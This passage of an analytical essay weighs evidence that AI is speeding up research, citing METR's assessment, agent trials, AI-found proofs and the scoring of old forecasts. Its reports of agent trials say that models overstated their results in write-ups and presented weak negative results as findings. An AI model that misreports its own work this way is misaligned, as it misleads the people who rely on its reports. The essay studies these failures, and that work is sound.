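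where $s$ is the importance of coding. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises 2.8 times if $s$ is one half and doubles if $s$ is one third. Kwa's models all put the gain above two, but they assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new lines are padding, the gains in this example fall to 2 and 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

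METR made the most thorough outside assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

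METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7,$$

which is the number that Lifland and colleagues put into their forecast. Starting from 1.4 instead would give about 1.3. The forecast for 2027 is therefore sensitive to a choice of data on which the evidence is unsettled.

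The 80 percent figure is a judgement, because no one can observe how Anthropic would have done in 2026 without AI. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck ahead. But Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers have to trust METR on those points, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

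METR has also run a randomised pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is clean evidence that newer models help more, but the pilot covered only one task and had no group working without AI.

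### Asking AI to do a whole project

In the company data, people choose the questions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could come up with a new idea of its own (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It picked a recent method for training language models in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the method to invent something as good, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

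The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Researchers also try many ideas that fail and go unpublished, so a typical researcher given the same problem and budget might not have matched that method either. The test also covers only one invention and goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better, but their training data already included the method.

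Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They call this method shadow evaluation. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

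The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers. They rejected those ideas after testing them on tiny or artificial data sets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of their model budget unspent. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw almost all the same failures.

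The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions. Two papers is also a very small sample. But ordinary anonymous review has a worse flaw as a test, because a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each machine-written paper had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues add that when organisers of the same conference had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

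Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to speed up the training of a small language model, in 153 runs lasting up to eight days. Its agents beat the human baseline, but the company was not convinced that methods found this way would work for large models.

The models in these trials are already out of date. Epoch AI has tested newer ones on its staff's ordinary work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models met about 65 percent of the requirements, whereas an earlier attempt had failed at every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The models improved rapidly but still fell short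 in these tests, which apply only one small organisation's standards.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that AI can produce new knowledge. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, they are

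$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc.$$

For a table with 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of 20 × 19 × … × 1 products, or more than two billion billion, and they differ only in the signs of those products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that needs only about 5,000 steps. The proofs established that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the number of rows.

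Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. This means nobody has to trust the AI or a human reviewer. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Checking a proof by computer cannot establish where its ideas came from. The published successes also don't show how many problems the agents failed to solve.

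These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are less informative about medicine or biology, where no program can verify a conclusion and an experiment may take years. Even in AI research, where experiments are quick, the agents in the shadow evaluations failed largely because they could not judge whether their evidence was good enough.

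### Laboratory experiments

There is less evidence from laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40 percent. Over six rounds, the model proposed more than 36,000 mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. This is real experimental work, but people chose the goal, the result was a single number that machines could measure, and the test covered only one protein.

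Machines can also run an experiment correctly and misinterpret the results. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Many were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed.

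A recent test, described by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, directly measures whether an AI agent can notice that an assumption is wrong. The agent must work out how a sample of unknown material conducts heat, using a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and may design four more experiments. Sometimes the testers give it a simulator that leaves out some of the physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, without telling it. At default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably with missing physics. The strongest models have therefore begun to notice wrong assumptions in a small, well-defined problem, where the list of possible faults is much shorter than in a working laboratory.

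Individual success stories are poor evidence of how often AI helps. OpenAI says its collection of cases in which GPT-5 assisted scientists is "not a systematic sample". Drug trials would be more informative, because companies must usually register them before the results are known, but they take years.

### Counting papers

Qianyue Hao and colleagues looked for AI's effects on science across the scientific literature in "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus", published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

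Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics the papers covered. A program placed each paper on a map according to its content, with similar papers close together, and they compared how much of the map equal-sized samples covered. The papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of the map, and the papers citing them engaged with one another 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists to questions that already have a lot of data. This fits poorly with the search claim, which implies that machines should find things where nobody had thought to look.

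The figures for individual scientists may be confounded, because ambitious or well-funded researchers may both adopt AI early and publish more. This matters less for the result about topics, but the narrowing is small, and a narrower field isn't worse off if its questions are the productive ones. Most of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning as a tool, so the study cannot show what AI agents that choose their own questions would do.

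Language models have since made papers easier to write. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in December 2025 that scientists who began writing with them posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a website for early versions of papers, and over 50 percent more on similar sites for biology and social science. Among the papers written with this help, those with more sophisticated prose were less likely to be published in a journal, the reverse of the usual pattern. A rise in the number of papers may therefore reflect easier writing more than additional discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that AI could slow science if it added papers faster than scientists could read and check them.

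## Scoring the old predictions and applying the score to AI forecasts

Critics of current AI forecasts can cite the predictions of 2008 to 2015 as a warning, because forecasters then also expected computers to change how science works soon. The strength of that warning depends on how many of the old predictions came true. Counting those requires rules for judging them, because hardly any had a date or a measure of success.

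### Keeping score

Ideally a scorer would fix the rules before seeing the results. Everyone now knows the results, so the rules should at least be explicit:

- For the enthusiasts, each field counts once, however many studies it has produced, and the most direct test in that field decides the outcome.
- A claim succeeds if it passed the test, beat a simple baseline or the rival method, and kept working.
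- A claim succeeds in part if it held in only some cases, or if the method relied on the kind of knowledge that the claim called unnecessary.
- Any other result is a failure.
- Years run from 2008, or from the date of a critic's prediction, to the year of the result.

Most enthusiasts spoke about science in general, so the first eight rows apply their claims to particular fields. The last five rows are predictions by critics.

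| Field | Claim | Version | Test | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Software needs no grammar | Prediction | WMT contest, 2024 | Success | 16 |
| Genetics | Scanning everything beats testing favoured genes | Search | Depression genes in large samples, 2019 | Success | 11 |
| Protein shapes | Correlations are enough to predict the shape | Prediction | Blind contest, 2020 | Partial: very accurate, with biology and chemistry built in | 12 |
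| Weather | Past weather is enough to forecast from | Prediction | Daily use at ECMWF, 2025 | Partial: beat the physics-based model, but learned from the output of such models | 17 |
| Medicine | Patient records can take the place of trials | Replacement | 32 drug trials repeated in insurance records, 2023 | Partial: close to the trials in about half | 15 |
| Flu | Web searches can track illness | Prediction | Public use until 2015 | Failure | 7 |
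| Life outcomes | Thousands of facts about a child predict its future | Prediction | Fragile Families contest, 2020 | Failure: slightly better than four variables | 12 |
| Cell responses | Data on millions of cells predict the effect of changing a gene | Prediction | Comparison with sums and averages, 2025 | Failure, though the scoring is in dispute | 17 |
| Algorithms in general | Blind reliance on them will lead to trouble (the statistician in *Wired's theory*, 2008) | Against prediction | Errors of Google Flu Trends, 2014 | Success | 6 |
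| Computation in general | Without constraints from theory it will only memorise (Pereira, 2008) | Against replacement | WMT contest, 2024 | Failure | 16 |
| Biology and social science | New theories will be complex models that their makers may not fully understand (Norvig, 2008) | Against replacement | Protein and life-outcome contests, 2020 | Partial: right about proteins | 12 |
| Weather | Without theory, a forecaster can only look for past days like today (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) | Against prediction | ObsCast, 2026 | Failure | 9 |
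| Complex systems | Learning programs will struggle, and progress will come from mixing data with theory (Succi and Coveney, 2018) | Against prediction | Protein contest, 2020 | Partial: right about the mixture | 2 |

The table has no row for physics among the enthusiasts' claims, because a program that finds an equation has produced a theory, so it hasn't replaced theory, and the searches for new particles have not settled which approach works better. The table also omits two of the critics' predictions, the Princeton forecast about theory and Carroll's view of the purpose of science, because nobody could say what would refute them.

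### How much the rules matter

The enthusiasts have two successes, three partial successes and three failures. A common way to turn such a count into a probability for the next case is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the 18th century. With $k$ successes in $n$ cases, the estimate is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a scorer doesn't conclude from a single failure that success is impossible. If only full successes count, the estimated chance that the next claim of this kind succeeds is $(2+1)/(8+2) = 0.30$. If partial successes count too, it is $(5+1)/(8+2) = 0.60$.

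Other defensible choices change the estimate further. Someone could argue that the prediction claim allows people to know physics and chemistry, as long as they don't need to know why the predictions work. Proteins and weather would then be full successes, and the strict estimate would rise to 0.50. If someone scored only the full replacement claim, that a field can drop its theories, translation might be the only success, for an estimate of 0.20.

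The critics did about as well as the enthusiasts. They had one success, two partial successes and two failures, which gives a score of 0.29 or 0.57, depending on whether partial successes count as failures or successes. Both sides were too confident about cases they had not examined. The critics' only full success was the safest prediction on the list, that something would go wrong somewhere.

Eight cases are also very few. If we assume beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, two successes in eight give a 95 percent range for the rate of about 0.07 to 0.60, and five in eight give about 0.30 to 0.86. Even these ranges are too narrow because they treat the cases as independent, when translation, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting all improved through advances in the same technology, large neural networks.

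The score also depends on the date of the count. In 2015 only the flu prediction had a result, and it was a failure. The two full successes took 11 and 16 years. When predictions have no deadlines, scoring them early will record more failures than waiting.

The list also depends on which predictions people remember. Critics remembered Anderson's essay because it was provocative. Writers who said in 2008 that statistics would gradually become more useful in biology attracted no rebuttals, and nobody counts their predictions as successes. A record built from famous claims will therefore make forecasters in general look worse than they were.

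These faults are typical of old forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, to learn how far the foundation he worked for should trust its own. He concluded that he could learn little from them. Forecasters had worded their claims too vaguely or had not said how confident they were. One forecast from 1964, for example, promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which is too vague to check. Forecasters also seldom left a simple baseline for comparison, and most had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check. Anderson's essay has all of these faults.

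### Choosing the past cases

A deeper difficulty is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose a 60-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. His chance of living to 80 looks poor if a doctor compares him with other smokers and good if the doctor compares him with other runners. Very few men do both, and no rule determines which group is the right one. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that this difficulty, usually raised against people who define probability as a frequency, also affects most other accounts of probability.

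*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot settle the probability of a single case. The forecast that AI will soon do scientific research is a single case, so this limit applies to it.

It resembles "data will replace theory" in being a sweeping claim about computers and science, and the record of such claims is a reason for caution. But it is also a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do a year or two ahead, and recent predictions of that kind have a very different record.

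### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI against what happened over 18 months, starting with his own. In March 2025 he had published informal estimates of where AI would be by the end of 2026, and in August 2025 he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects formal forecasts. The panel let him compare his forecasts with those of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events.

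Todd forecast that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel forecast. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On a programming test, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Three of the five outcomes fell inside the range Todd had given, and in the other two he had forecast much slower progress than occurred.

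Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and he estimated that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

One of his explanations is that people expect linear progress when it is exponential. Suppose a score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months. After two years it is 32 percent, but a forecaster who saw the first gain of 2 points and expected the same gain every six months would predict 10 percent.

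Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes, in about 2054. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027, but AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

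Todd's count also has weaknesses. He graded himself, and most of his questions concerned test scores and revenue, which had been rising fast when he answered them. One trend could explain most of the misses, so they are not many separate pieces of evidence. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did not underestimate AI's test scores by much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were too optimistic about a test of fixing software, predicting 88 percent when the result was 80.9. They expected three AI companies to earn $16 billion a year, about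 half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that one of the tests they predicted best, a set of machine-learning problems, has cleaner tasks and quicker feedback than real research, so a high score does not show that AI can automate research.

More aggressive forecasters overestimated the pace of progress in most respects. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they described, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

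The record looks worse when the predictions chosen are bolder. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September, five had come due, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's record and the Ledger's can both be accurate, because people underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks that a computer can score, and famous people overestimated how soon it would change a profession.

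### Forecasts over decades

Todd's forecasts covered a year or two, but Amodei's claim about compressing decades of biology covers up to ten years. The best-known test of long-range forecasts concerns a list, published in 1967, of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, expected by the year 2000. Decades later, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each item, and on average they accepted about 45. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) compares this with Kahn and Wiener's remark that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. He says they were hugely overconfident if that was their level of confidence, but grants that the remark is ambiguous.

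The average covers fields with very different accuracy. Albright (2002) found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributes this to the price of computing power, which had been falling for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The list also included human hibernation, for which there was no such trend.

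Forecasts of military technology have done well. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated 1990s predictions for 2020 as quite accurate. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76 percent or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Armed forces pay for much of the equipment that military writers predict, which may make it easier to forecast.

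Forecasters in one study underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022 and whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI results that occurred, and subject experts 24.6 percent. The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individually, they did no better than rules that assume no change or extend the current trend.

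The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about dangers later in the century, and found none. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about 2035. The share of past forecasts that came true varies by class, from 20 percent for the loudest claims about AI to about 80 percent for the computing forecasts of 1967, so critics and enthusiasts can each choose a base rate that supports their view.

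### Four conditions instead of one rate

It is more useful to ask what the successes had in common. Four conditions separate them fairly well from the failures:

- There were plentiful examples to learn from.
- The process was stable, so that what led to a result in the past would lead to it again.
- Someone could check an answer cheaply.
- Users did not need to know causes, or the data already settled the direction of cause.

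Translation met all four conditions, and weather forecasting nearly did. In genetics, inheritance settles the direction of cause. Google Flu Trends had few data points and an unstable process. The programs that predict cell responses had few experiments and had to answer a question about causes. The conditions are bound to fit these cases because they were drawn from them after the results were known. Applying them to new fields is a better test, and the four fields below differ a good deal.

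**Mathematics** meets the conditions best. A theorem that is true stays true, the literature is large, and a program can check a finished proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and stated the hypothesis correctly, used two separate tools to compare the theorem with the standard statement, and then ran several independent proof checkers written in different programming languages.

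Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The AI did not work alone, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks do not explain the proof and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis before anyone understands why it holds, which is closer to what Anderson described than anything in his essay. But the proof is a chain of deductions, which no amount of data about prime numbers could have supplied. Williams leaves open whether the AI's ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming.

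**AI research** partly meets the conditions. Experiments are quick, code and papers are plentiful, and a computer can score how fast a training program runs. Agents do well on such tasks. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and it is hard to check whether a research question was worth asking or whether the evidence was good enough. The shadow evaluations went wrong at those points. Researchers also need to know which change caused an improvement, but they can usually find out by rerunning the experiment without that change.

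In **laboratory biology**, some problems meet the conditions better than others. Predicting protein shapes met them well. Drug development has few successes to learn from, its patients differ from one another, its trials take years, and its questions are causal throughout. Robots make some checks cheaper, as in GPT-5's protein experiments, but only where a machine can measure the result. The forecast that AI will compress decades of medicine into a few years therefore depends on clinical trials, which have so far been the slowest step.

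**Social science** is the weakest of the four. Researchers sometimes have plenty of examples, such as the records on millions of people in Denmark and the Netherlands, but those records leave out events that shape people's lives. Checking a forecast of a child's grades takes six years. Governments mostly want to know what a policy would change, which can be hard to judge without an experiment. The Camden programme, for example, looked effective until researchers ran a randomised trial. AI could still help social scientists design experiments or read archives, but nothing in the track record of the older predictions suggests that it would make individual lives much easier to predict.

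### How far one record should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that the old record justifies. Take the forecast $F$ that AI will outdo the best human AI researchers by the end of 2028, and suppose that a reader gives it a 40 percent chance before thinking about history. Let $R$ be the strict record, two successes in eight. The reader must judge how likely such a record would be if the forecast were going to come true, and how likely if it were not. The two figures should be close, since whether web searches could track flu has little to do with whether machines can do research in 2028. Suppose they are 40 and 50 percent. Then

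$$P(F \mid R) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.16}{0.46} \approx 0.35.$$

The record lowers the reader's estimate from 40 percent to 35. If partial successes count, the record is mildly encouraging, and swapping the two likelihoods, 40 and 50 percent, raises the estimate to 45 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, the record would have to be six times as likely if the forecast fails as if it comes true, and eight loosely related cases cannot justify that ratio.

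Direct tests deserve far more weight. Suppose that in a larger round of shadow evaluations, human reviewers accepted most of the agents' papers, and that this result was three times as likely if the forecast was right as if it was wrong. The same reader's confidence in the forecast would rise from 40 percent to 67 percent.
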